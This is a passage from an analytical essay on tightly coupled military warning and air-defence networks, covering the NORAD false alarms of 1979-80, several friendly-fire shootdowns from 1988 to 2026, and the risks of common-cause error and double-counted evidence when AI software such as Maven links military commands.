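The next alarms began in the equipment that sent NORAD's warnings to the other posts. NORAD continuously sent test messages to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A minicomputer assembled each message after the main computers had finished their analysis. A 46-cent chip in the minicomputer failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so "000" could become "002" or "200".

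NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false numbers. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody raised an alert, and NORAD began a technical investigation. The timeline for 3 June comes from Hart and Goldwater and from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter:

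- **2:26 a.m., Eastern time:** SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack.
- **Within two minutes:** SAC ordered its crews to their bombers to start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard.
- **After six minutes:** SAC's display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles.
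- **After 12 minutes:** The Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and the duty officer called a Missile Display Conference. The display then showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.
- **Later in the alert:** The Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii.
- **After 32 minutes:** The conference ended. SAC ended its alert a minute later.

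> Failed chip → altered test messages (no error check) → displays at SAC and the Pentagon (unchecked) → bomber crews start engines
>
> Satellites and radars → no launches shown at any post → officers doubt the warning → **alarm stopped**
>
> Pentagon calls a conference to end the alarm → Pacific command post takes off

The last line shows a correction triggering another action. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the Pacific Command's procedures treated such a conference as a reason to launch its aircraft. A NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications*, links the launch to the calling of the conference. Officers had decided the warning was false before the aircraft took off, but the aircraft still stayed up for several hours.

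The same link had appeared on 14 March, when the Soviet Union fired real missiles in a training exercise. One missile's possible impact points included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the president's emergency aircraft began rolling in the same minute that the conference opened. Five minutes later the officers knew that the missiles would land in the Soviet Union.

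Sources also disagree about how long the June alarm lasted. Borning wrote that SAC cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds, while the Defense Department's timeline shows it ending after 33 minutes. The two figures may measure different events. Brown said that the right people recognised that the warning was false within two or three minutes. If the longer figure measures when forces stood down, that took about ten times as long as recognising the error.

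On 6 June NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as before, hoping the fault would recur so that engineers could find it. It recurred at 3:38 p.m., while the system was still connected to SAC. A software trap that engineers had installed after the first alarm failed to catch it. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and bomber crews started their engines again.

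> Failed chip → altered test messages (trap fails) → displays at SAC and the Pentagon → bomber crews start engines
>
> No launches from the sensors → NORAD expresses no confidence in the warning → **alarm stopped before a Threat Assessment Conference**

This time SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. The president's emergency aircraft, which had taxied into position on 3 June, did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

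### Why disagreement helped

Air Force personnel gave the senators three reasons for doubting the June warnings. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers on the displays did not change as they would in a real attack, and command posts were seeing different attacks. At one point on 3 June, SAC's display showed thousands of missiles while the Pentagon's showed none.

A fault that produces a believable attack warning is harder to catch than one that produces nonsense. The software behind the November warning was meant to imitate a Soviet attack, and the same picture appeared at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. Only the direct sensor data contradicted it. NORAD's staff could not tell at first whether the warning was false, whereas the officers on duty in June suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

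Disagreement between the displays helped only because officers could find out which one to believe. Without sensor data of their own, the staff at SAC would have known that something was wrong but not whether the missiles were real. The disagreement also did not stop the bomber crews from starting their engines, because SAC's standing instruction applied whether or not anyone believed the warning.

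### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, later defence secretary. He wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone the president, Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches. The story is usually dated to 9 November 1979, as in the National Security Archive's 2012 collection, but it may belong to 3 June 1980, the date Kimball gives.

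The 2020 release includes Odom's remark about the June conference: "I monitored the call last night – eerie". This indicates that he was on the line during the June alarm, although he mentions only listening to the call, not waking Brzezinski. The missile counts also fit June better. SAC's display showed 200 missiles and then 2,020 more, for a total of 2,220, compared with 1,400 in November.

Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and it may include details from a third night, 3 October 1979. At 4 a.m., the Pentagon called Odom because a radar had wrongly reported a missile heading for the sea off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski about the call afterwards in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), noting that the duty officers had considered bringing him in. The story is therefore poor evidence of how close either the November or the June alarm came to reaching the president.

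### Did the safeguards work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. They found that machines had produced false information, people had judged it correctly, and the system as a whole had "worked properly". They considered starting the bombers' engines a sensible precaution, because senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before an attack. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) of the State Department compared the computer to a burglar alarm with no direct part in any decision to retaliate.

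Brown advised Carter to take the same position in public and say that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. But in his private memo of 7 June, he called the situation "very serious" and wrote that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. The two statements are consistent, because his confidence that no such action would occur rested on the people who checked the computers' output.

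The senators noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether those officers could have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. An enemy might introduce such data deliberately.

Bracken was impressed by how far the failure of one cheap chip had spread, and thought that praising the warning system for its success was "to miss the point". He wrote that if the June alarm had gone on a little longer, someone would have woken the president to say that he had 14 minutes to leave the White House and choose a response. Nearly 100 B-52s would have been on their way to positions over the Arctic.

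Borning agreed with the officials that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles. Procedures gave people time to notice the fault and required confirmation from an independent system. He also agreed with Bracken about the coupling, and noted that Soviet forces might have seen some of the American preparations and begun their own. The Pentagon detected no rise in Soviet readiness after 3 June, but its officials would not rule out that another false alarm could start a chain reaction.

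He expected officers to be slower to blame a computer during a crisis. He also worried about computers taking over sensor fusion because people could no longer do it fast enough. People would then have less time to check the result, and the software would not usually show when a situation was beyond what it could handle. Nobody had tested the American and Soviet systems with both on high alert, and he saw no safe way to do so.

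The officials and their critics were mostly describing different links. Information was tightly coupled, since a false number reached SAC with no human check. Some protective actions were tightly coupled too, because a warning or a conference was enough to move aircraft. The decision to fire nuclear weapons was much more loosely coupled. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) argued that critics often overlooked the people between warning and launch. But Marsh also found that accidental war would be significantly more likely if the United States adopted launch on warning, which would couple the decision to fire more tightly to the warning.

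The alarms give the officials good evidence about peacetime. The June alarms extend that evidence slightly, because relations were already tense after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the alarms provide little evidence about a crisis in which both sides' forces are on alert and some of the detected launches are real. Scott Sagan similarly objected that a Soviet missile test at the same moment might have led to a more dangerous response.

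### What the repairs changed

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) and the senators' report describe the main repairs. Some loosened the coupling, while others only made a particular error easier to catch.

| Repair | What it changed | Effect on coupling |
|---|---|---|
| A $16 million test centre outside Cheyenne Mountain | Engineers could test software away from the live system | Looser, because it removed a connection |
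| A new format for line tests | A corrupted test no longer looked like an attack | Looser, because a line test could no longer easily become a warning |
| Error-checking codes | Computers could detect an altered message | Little change, but errors were easier to catch |
| A display of outgoing messages at NORAD | NORAD could see what it was sending to others | Little change, but staff could find a fault sooner |
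| Release of outgoing warnings by NORAD's commander | A person stood between the analysis and the other posts | Looser, at some cost in time |
| A new instruction for SAC's duty officer | Under most conditions, the officer compared NORAD's warning with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers | Looser between warning and action |

The change at SAC addressed the step at which false numbers had led armed forces to move. It would have given the duty officer a reason to wait on both 3 and 6 June, whatever had caused the numbers. The new message format was narrower because it addressed only one way a fault could look like an attack.

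Error-checking codes were already standard in computing. The sender calculates a short code from a message, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If a 0 has become a 2 on the way, the two codes should differ and the receiver can reject the message. In a shorter essay with the same title as his 1987 article, Borning called it "a grave oversight" to send reports of a nuclear attack without such a check.

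Before the November alarm, NORAD had asked for the most obvious fix, a separate computer for testing, but the request was turned down for lack of funds. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone".

Hart and Goldwater also wanted to preserve the existing separation between NORAD, which decided whether an attack was under way, and SAC, which managed much of the response. The Air Force had divided management of the warning system among four commands, and some people had suggested simplifying it by putting the system under SAC. The senators favoured a single manager for the equipment but wanted different commanders to judge the warning and respond to it.

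In 1985 GAO told Congress that false reports were continuing despite the repairs, and that computers at NORAD and the other command posts still did not process data identically. Identical processing would spare officers some confusion, but it would also remove one of the clues that had helped them in June 1980, so they would depend even more on the direct feeds from the sensors.

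## Shootdowns by networked air defences

The officers handling the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could compare two sources of evidence and had several minutes before anyone would have to make an irreversible decision. An air-defence crew may have less time and only a single doubtful track. Since 1988, US forces and one ally have repeatedly fired on aircraft they had no reason to attack, despite radars, data links and IFF equipment that should have prevented it.

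The links may have spread or created an error, been missing when a crew needed them, or failed without the crew knowing. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

### The Vincennes and the track with two numbers

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with military aircraft. The flight was climbing along a regular air route to Dubai. The crew of Vincennes mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and, about seven minutes after take-off, fired two missiles that killed all 290 people aboard.

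Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Aegis recorded its own data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, could compare the radar data with what the crew had told their captain. The radar had tracked the aircraft climbing steadily, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. An operator had also attributed a military IFF (identification friend or foe) reply to the airliner. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the equipment set to the airport's position after the airliner had moved away.

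One explanation for the false reports of a descent is that the data link changed the airliner's track number. Ships sharing tracks over Link 11 gave each track a four-digit number. Vincennes numbered the airliner 4474, while the frigate Sides, which had also detected it, numbered it 4131. The system matched the two tracks and kept 4131. The merge worked as intended and removed a duplicate that might have misled someone. But the crew were also discussing the aircraft over the ship's voice circuits, where they had to remember the change themselves. According to later analyses, the network also reused 4474 for a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received correct data for that aircraft rather than for the airliner.

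Nobody has proved that this happened. Fogarty's investigation gave more weight to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously make the evidence fit. The displays made that easier because the large screens did not show altitude. Officers had to read it from a small numerical display and compare successive figures to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

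Less linking would have avoided the change of track number. More linking might also have helped, because the crew could not listen to the airliner's conversation with civilian controllers. They had a printed timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. The captain of Sides, who was watching the same aircraft, judged that it was no threat, so the two ships reached different judgements despite sharing a track. The case best supports a narrower claim, that a hazard arises when one channel updates automatically and another depends on people's memory.

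### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed how Patriot batteries performed in the 2003 Iraq war. The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, but they had no general air-defence role. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success.

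Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it belonged to the enemy.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how well Patriot suited its operators, explains that the Tornado had been mistaken for an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Each error put the aircraft into a category that crews were allowed to shoot at. The limits on the batteries' role did not protect the pilots, because those limits depended on correct classification.

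The first of three shortfalls the board identified was IFF, which performed very poorly. Training exercises had revealed the problem many times, and the board could not understand why nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

Units also lacked a shared picture. The communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there", though the board thought people tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis ships and AWACS aircraft routinely did share and match their data. A battery could be "very much alone", and some batteries had only a weak connection to their own battalion headquarters.

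The third shortfall was that Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army trained operators to trust its software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights.

To correct this, the board wanted air-defence systems to share more data but to be less tightly coupled in how they acted on it, with operators having more control over what a battery did. The board also recommended safe return corridors, which are agreed routes for friendly aircraft flying home. A corridor still works when the electronics fail, although an enemy who discovers it could use it too.

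These findings better explain why such accidents were likely than why each one happened. The board acknowledged that it often had too little data to establish exact causes, and its full report is classified.

### One mistake in a million

Scharre quoted the board's estimate that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The board's figures were about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 flights, which would give about 2.46 million observations if each unit had observed each flight once. Many flights never came within range of many units, but a unit could also observe the same flight several times.

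Suppose each observation has the same small, independent chance of leading to a friendly aircraft being treated as a target. The earlier formula for yearly accident risks then gives the chance of at least one mistake, with 2.46 million observations in place of the number of years.

| Chance of a mistake per observation | Expected mistakes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 25 | Almost certain |
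| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.025 | 2% |

A system that misjudged friendly aircraft once in a million times would have about a 70 per cent chance of making two or more mistakes, so it could easily have produced the two shootdowns of 2003.

In practice, different batteries' observations are correlated. A jet with a faulty transponder may look suspicious to every battery it passes, and a software fault may affect every battery at once. This bunches mistakes together without changing their expected number, so a long quiet period can end in several shootdowns.

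The Patriot's error rate looks far worse when measured against engagements rather than flights. Patriots mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, so 99.995 per cent of flights ended without such a shootdown. But US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, a rate Hawley calls unacceptable.

The second figure is so high because real targets were rare. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about one engagement in 450, while if it had fired none, every engagement would have been a mistake. An error rate measured in a test with many enemy missiles is therefore a poor guide to how far a crew should trust a "hostile" label when there are few or none.

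Testers would need about three million independent observations without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a million. They could get that many by replaying recorded flights through the software, but recordings, like simulators, cover only some kinds of problems.

### What Patriot crews had learned to trust

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how such accidents had become almost inevitable in the Patriot force. He was concerned that operators lacked vigilance and had "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues spent much of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry reports, interviewing people and watching crews train.

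They traced the problem to design decisions made years earlier. Engineers had automated many functions and left operators to do whatever the system could not. But the engineers had paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train them. Over 25 years, Patriot operators had gradually gone from controlling a weapon by hand to supervising an automatic one, while their training and procedures changed much less.

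A series of operational tests had shown the Army that the software could confuse one kind of object with another. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not take the warnings into account. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, including greater use of artificial intelligence. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 added to confidence in the system, and the force's culture stressed "trusting the system without question".

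The Army trained crews by rewarding them for performing drills quickly and correctly, so they could master the routine and still be unprepared for an unusual track. It also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Its own inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley warned against blaming the crews too heavily, because they had largely done what the Army had taught them. Psychologists call this kind of over-reliance on automated systems automation bias.

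Hawley's explanation is persuasive about the force as a whole, but it was written after the outcome was known, and two shootdowns are too few to show how much each cause contributed. The same training and trust also contributed to the nine missile engagements, so more doubt could have done harm too. Hawley proposed giving crews the expertise to tell doubtful cases from clear ones and having soldiers make the final decision on whether to fire. The Defense Science Board also wanted training to include confusing situations and surprises.

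### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F from the aircraft carrier it was escorting, the Harry S. Truman. The strike group was in the Red Sea, under attack from the Houthi movement in Yemen. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes a US official who said the group had just destroyed two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air. The F/A-18F had been on a refuelling mission.

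The Navy published a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Problems had been building for weeks before the shootdown. *Five minutes of chaos*, an Air Force Times article (Seck, 2025), reports that Link 16 had been degraded, with regular outages, and that the IFF system had repeated faults. It also reports that Link 16 was down from about 6 to 9 p.m. on the evening before the shootdown, and that the watch team later acted on a "false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Gettysburg had reached the Red Sea only four days earlier.

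Several ordinary events then reduced what the crew knew:

- A new shift took over in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were flying back to the carrier. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction.
- The ship had recently landed a helicopter, and the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage during the landing. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the watch team had no clear understanding of which identification functions were working.
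- The returning jets appeared on the displays as "unknown", although the investigation found several other signs that they were friendly.

Someone then mistook the refuelling jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, and Gettysburg fired. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the two airmen watching the missile change course towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered both. Gettysburg fired a second missile at another F/A-18, but the missile deactivated before impact. Nobody gave the order to hold fire that would have ended the episode, which lasted almost five minutes.

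The crew of Gettysburg had only five minutes to correct a tactical picture that had been wrong since they came on watch. Someone on another ship or aircraft would still have had time to object, if they had known what the cruiser was about to do and had a working way to contact the ship.

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes insufficient joint training between the cruiser and the strike group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague is making a mistake. The summary of the shootdown does not mention Link 16 or IFF.

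The two explanations are compatible. Faulty equipment left the jets without friendly labels, and poor training and teamwork kept the crew from compensating. But a reader of the summary alone might conclude that better teamwork was the only fix needed. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), officials repeatedly stressed that this and three other accidents during the deployment were preventable.

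### When a link half works

A partial failure of a data link can be more dangerous than a complete one because the crew may wrongly believe the link is working. If they know it is dead, officers can ask for positions by voice, keep friendly aircraft to agreed routes and demand more evidence before firing. They have no reason to take these precautions if they think the link is sound.

The danger comes from how people interpret missing information. Suppose 20 friendly jets are returning to a carrier while one enemy missile approaches, and the missile always appears as "unknown". If the links and IFF correctly label 99 per cent of the jets, an average of 0.2 jets will be unlabelled, so an unknown track has about an 83 per cent chance of being the missile. If faults leave half of the jets unlabelled, ten jets will also appear as unknown, and the chance falls to about 9 per cent.

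The symbol on the display stays the same when the condition of the equipment changes, so a crew needs to know that condition to interpret the symbol. On Gettysburg, a missing friendly label had become weak evidence of a threat, but the new shift had not been told.

A partly working link can be worse than no link. Without one, every friendly jet would normally have appeared as "unknown", and the crew could hardly have read anything into that label. The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown was similar in that the helicopters carried working IFF equipment, but it was set to a code that the fighters were not expecting.

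Counting friendly aircraft could expose such a fault. If the carrier has 12 jets in the air and the cruiser's display shows nine friendly ones, three are missing, and any unknown track might be one of them. Software could compare the two counts every few seconds and show the result beside the tracks. It would need to get the carrier's count without relying on Link 16, or the same outage would disable the check.

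### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026

The two most recent episodes happened during the US war with Iran, and much less is known about them.

On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, published its account the same day. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It adds that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and that the cause was under investigation.

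The press report *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) attributes all three losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, though early rumours had blamed a ground battery such as Patriot. Unconfirmed videos appear to show a fighter close behind an F-15E, within visual range, and the damage suggested a small heat-seeking missile. The F-15E crews may have had no warning, because such a missile does not need to emit radar signals.

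A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that he could not see how anyone would make this mistake. He thought one accidental launch was conceivable, but not three. He suggested that a ground controller might have directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the pilot then saw what he expected to see. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the incident closely resembles the Black Hawk shootdown.

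The official phrase "air defenses" could cover either a ground battery or a fighter on patrol, so the two accounts do not necessarily conflict. But the difference matters greatly for the study of linked systems. If a ground battery fired automatically, the incident would repeat the problem of 2003. If a pilot fired at close range, it would show that a person looking directly at an aircraft can still misidentify it, whatever information the network has given him. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that the Congressional Research Service counted all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. This establishes who caused the losses but not why, and investigators do not appear to have published an explanation.

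In the second episode, on 4 December, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected, and rescuers recovered him in good condition. Two days later, Central Command's preliminary assessment attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft", after Iran had launched several drones and missiles at shipping and US forces (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). A full investigation was continuing.

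That statement does not specify the type of aircraft responsible, what its crew thought they were aiming at, or whether any data link or IFF equipment had failed. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) cited an unnamed US official who confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) noted that it was still unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly.

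The most detailed explanation comes from a New York Times report summarised by DeCamp in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (2026). Before Central Command's statement, the leading theory was that a second F-16 had fired. Its pilot may have been aiming at an Iranian cruise missile without realising that his weapon had locked on to the other F-16. The alternative was an Iranian air-defence missile, but Hürriyet Daily News' *US probes possible friendly fire in F-16 downing over Hormuz* relays evidence against it. Intelligence agencies had detected no flashes on the ground that would indicate Iranian fire, and intercepted messages showed Iranian officials asking one another who had brought the jet down.

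If the cruise-missile theory is right, the pilot may have correctly identified a threat and then attacked something else. That would differ from the failure on Gettysburg, where the crew targeted a friendly jet because they had misidentified it. Better track sharing might not have helped unless it also showed the pilot which object his weapon was following.

On the same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new term implies that the error occurs when someone aims a weapon. In the Patriot and Gettysburg cases, the error began well before that, with a wrong label or a faulty link, so investigators will need to look further back.

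### The cases side by side

| Case | The mistake | What went wrong with the links | Too much, too little or false confidence? | Official evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Took an airliner for a fighter | One aircraft had two track numbers; no access to civilian controllers' radio | Some of the first two | Published investigation |
| Patriot, 2003 | Took two jets for missiles | Weak IFF, isolated batteries, largely automatic operation | Too little shared information, and too close a connection between label and shot | Public summary; full report classified |
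| Gettysburg, 2024 | Took a jet for a cruise missile | Link 16 and IFF faults that the watch team did not know about | False confidence | Redacted investigation |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Attacked three US jets | Unknown | Unknown | Short statement |
| Hormuz, 2026 | Targeted a US jet, possibly instead of a cruise missile | Unknown | Unknown | Preliminary statement |

No published evidence shows that modern AI caused any of these shootdowns. Aegis and Patriot relied on older, rule-based automation, and the findings on Gettysburg concern radios, transponders, radar coverage and people. The US military used Maven to choose targets in Iran in 2026, but Central Command did not mention it or any other AI software in its statements on the Kuwait and Hormuz shootdowns. These shootdowns are evidence about the kind of network that armed forces are now adding AI to.

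### What each position can claim

The best evidence for closer linking comes from 2003. The Defense Science Board found that some batteries lacked information held elsewhere in the same force, and it recommended more sharing. Contact with civilian controllers might also have saved Flight 655. But Gettysburg already had a modern data link, and the link's unreliability contributed to the shootdown. The evidence therefore supports links that work in combat and alert operators when they fail, which are harder to deliver than a new connection.

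Perrow's followers can point to Gettysburg, where a shift change, a helicopter landing, an earlier outage and a faulty IFF transponder system combined within a few hours. None of these would have been alarming alone. The renumbered track on Vincennes, if it did mislead the crew, is a clearer example, because the data link and the voice circuits were both working normally. The Patriot case supports the theory less well, because testers had already found that the software misclassified tracks. Gettysburg has a similar weakness, since some people on board knew about the IFF faults and did not report them. An accident that begins with a known and uncorrected fault looks more like the result of poor management than of something inherent in the system.

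That supports the researchers who stress organisation. Hawley's account of Patriot training and the Navy's findings on Gettysburg both describe crews that lacked habits those researchers had admired on aircraft carriers, such as constant joint practice and readiness to interrupt a superior. Ding's argument about users' role in software design also fits the Patriot case. Yet Gettysburg was escorting a carrier in the same Navy whose flight decks had inspired the theory. Good habits on one ship evidently do not spread to another by themselves, and a network can connect two crews that have hardly trained together.

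The shootdowns support warnings against letting a machine's label lead almost directly to a shot and against assuming that a shared picture is complete. None of the three investigated cases clearly shows the central fear of critics of linking, that an error in one service's system will spread through the network to another's weapons. The missile-warning alarms are much better evidence that errors spread.

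All of these comparisons are limited because they include only failures. Link 16 and IFF must have stopped crews from firing at friendly aircraft many times, but there is no public count of these cases. Armed forces could supply part of the missing evidence by recording each time a crew reclassifies a "hostile" track as friendly, and why.

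## What changes when AI makes the link

The data link that renumbered Flight 655's track in 1988 followed a rule that engineers had written and could look up afterwards. An AI link interprets the data it passes on, and nobody can look up its rules in a list. It may spread some errors that an older link would not have, and detect others that would have gone through. The evidence so far comes from arguments from probability, one poorly documented strike in Iran and experiments with civilian software.

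### One model behind many displays

When every command uses the same software, a fault in that software can reach every command. Croxton reported that Maven has already replaced several older analysis systems. Besides merging data in the Iran war, Maven identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how that unit should attack and with which munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An error in the merged data therefore carries over into the plan, and an officer who checks the plan against that data will find that they agree.

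In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes a similar warning from Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Feldstein thinks a design flaw can easily cause "outsized problems" because software now does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommended targets.

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate the cost of a shared weakness. Let p be the chance that one part fails when someone needs it. Let β (beta) be the share of those failures whose cause disables both parts at once. The chance that two similar parts fail together is then roughly:

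βp + ((1−β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. If p is 0.01 and β is 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.001 and coincidences contribute 0.000081. Joint failure is then about 11 times as likely as it would be if the parts failed independently.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both parts fail | Compared with independent parts |
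|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | Same |
| 0.1 | 1 in 925 | 11 times likelier |
| 0.5 | 1 in 199 | 50 times likelier |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 times likelier |

Two commands that run the same model on the same image are in the bottom row, because the second command's answer adds no information. Two commands that run it on different images are somewhere in between. Improving the model helps less when failures are not independent. If p falls to a tenth, joint failures become 100 times rarer for independent parts, but only about 11 times rarer when β is 0.1.

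Testers could estimate β for a pair of AI systems by giving both the same images and counting how often both are wrong. If each is wrong on 10 per cent of images and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 per cent. A much higher figure would mean that one is a poor check on the other.

Bad weather is an obvious common cause. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved since then, but a storm would still affect every command watching the same area.

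A shared platform also has a safety advantage, because one correction can reach every user. At Dhahran in 1991, the corrected Patriot software arrived a day too late because someone had to carry it to each battery. But users must first notice that something is wrong. In June 1980, mismatched displays helped officers do that, and users lose this clue when every display draws on the same model.

### Counting the same evidence twice

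Commanders rightly gain confidence when a second source confirms the first, but they can be misled if the second report is a copy of the first.

Suppose the odds that a missile launcher is hidden in a certain wood are 1 to 1,000 before any reports arrive. Then someone reports a launcher there, and such a report is 50 times more likely if a launcher is present than if it is not. The odds rise to 50 to 1,000, a probability of just under 5 per cent. A second, independent report of the same quality would multiply the odds by 50 again, to 2,500 to 1,000, a probability of 71 per cent.

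If the second report only repeats the first, the probability should stay just under 5 per cent. Software that treats the two as independent will show 71 per cent, and a third copy will raise that to more than 99 per cent, although there has been only one observation.

Older networks can make this mistake too, for example when one radar's track returns to its owner through another command. These duplicates are fairly easy to find because the positions and times match. AI links can make duplicates much harder to recognise. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven takes in material from language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which scan and summarise documents. If software detects a launcher in a drone video, an analyst mentions the detection in a report, and a language model summarises the report, the summary will have different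 wording, a later date and a different author from the original detection. A program that looks for identical entries will therefore count the summary as new evidence.

The best remedy is to attach the original observation's identity to everything derived from it, so that software can trace two reports to the same video. Where the origin is unknown, designers can set the software to give the second report no weight. This prevents double counting but also discards real confirmation. If the two reports were independent, the display would show 5 per cent when the correct figure was 71 per cent, and a commander might ignore a real launcher.

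### How doubt and age disappear

An image-recognition model usually gives a label and a score, such as "launcher, 70 per cent". If the next system has a field for the type of object but none for the score, it stores only "launcher". A third system may then rank the launcher as a target, and nobody who sees the ranking will know that the identification was uncertain.

Small doubts also add up along a chain. Suppose an object's identification, its location and its link to an enemy unit are each 90 per cent likely to be right, independently of one another. The chance that all three are right is 73 per cent. If every system records its conclusion as a fact, the commander sees the target with no indication of this uncertainty.

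Keeping the score does not fully solve the problem. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article by a defence analyst in Small Wars Journal, describes a hypothetical case in which a friendly army is using a Soviet-era tank. A model that has learned to associate such tanks with the enemy labels it hostile with 89 per cent confidence. The score reflects how closely the tank resembles the model's training examples, which did not include friendly crews. The article recommends that displays show how far a model's confidence scores can be trusted, when each sensor last reported and which signatures are unverified.

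The age of data can get lost in a similar way. A record may have one date for when a satellite took the picture and another for when someone last copied or reviewed the entry. If only the second date reaches the next system, a seven-year-old picture can appear to be a day old.

### The Minab school strike

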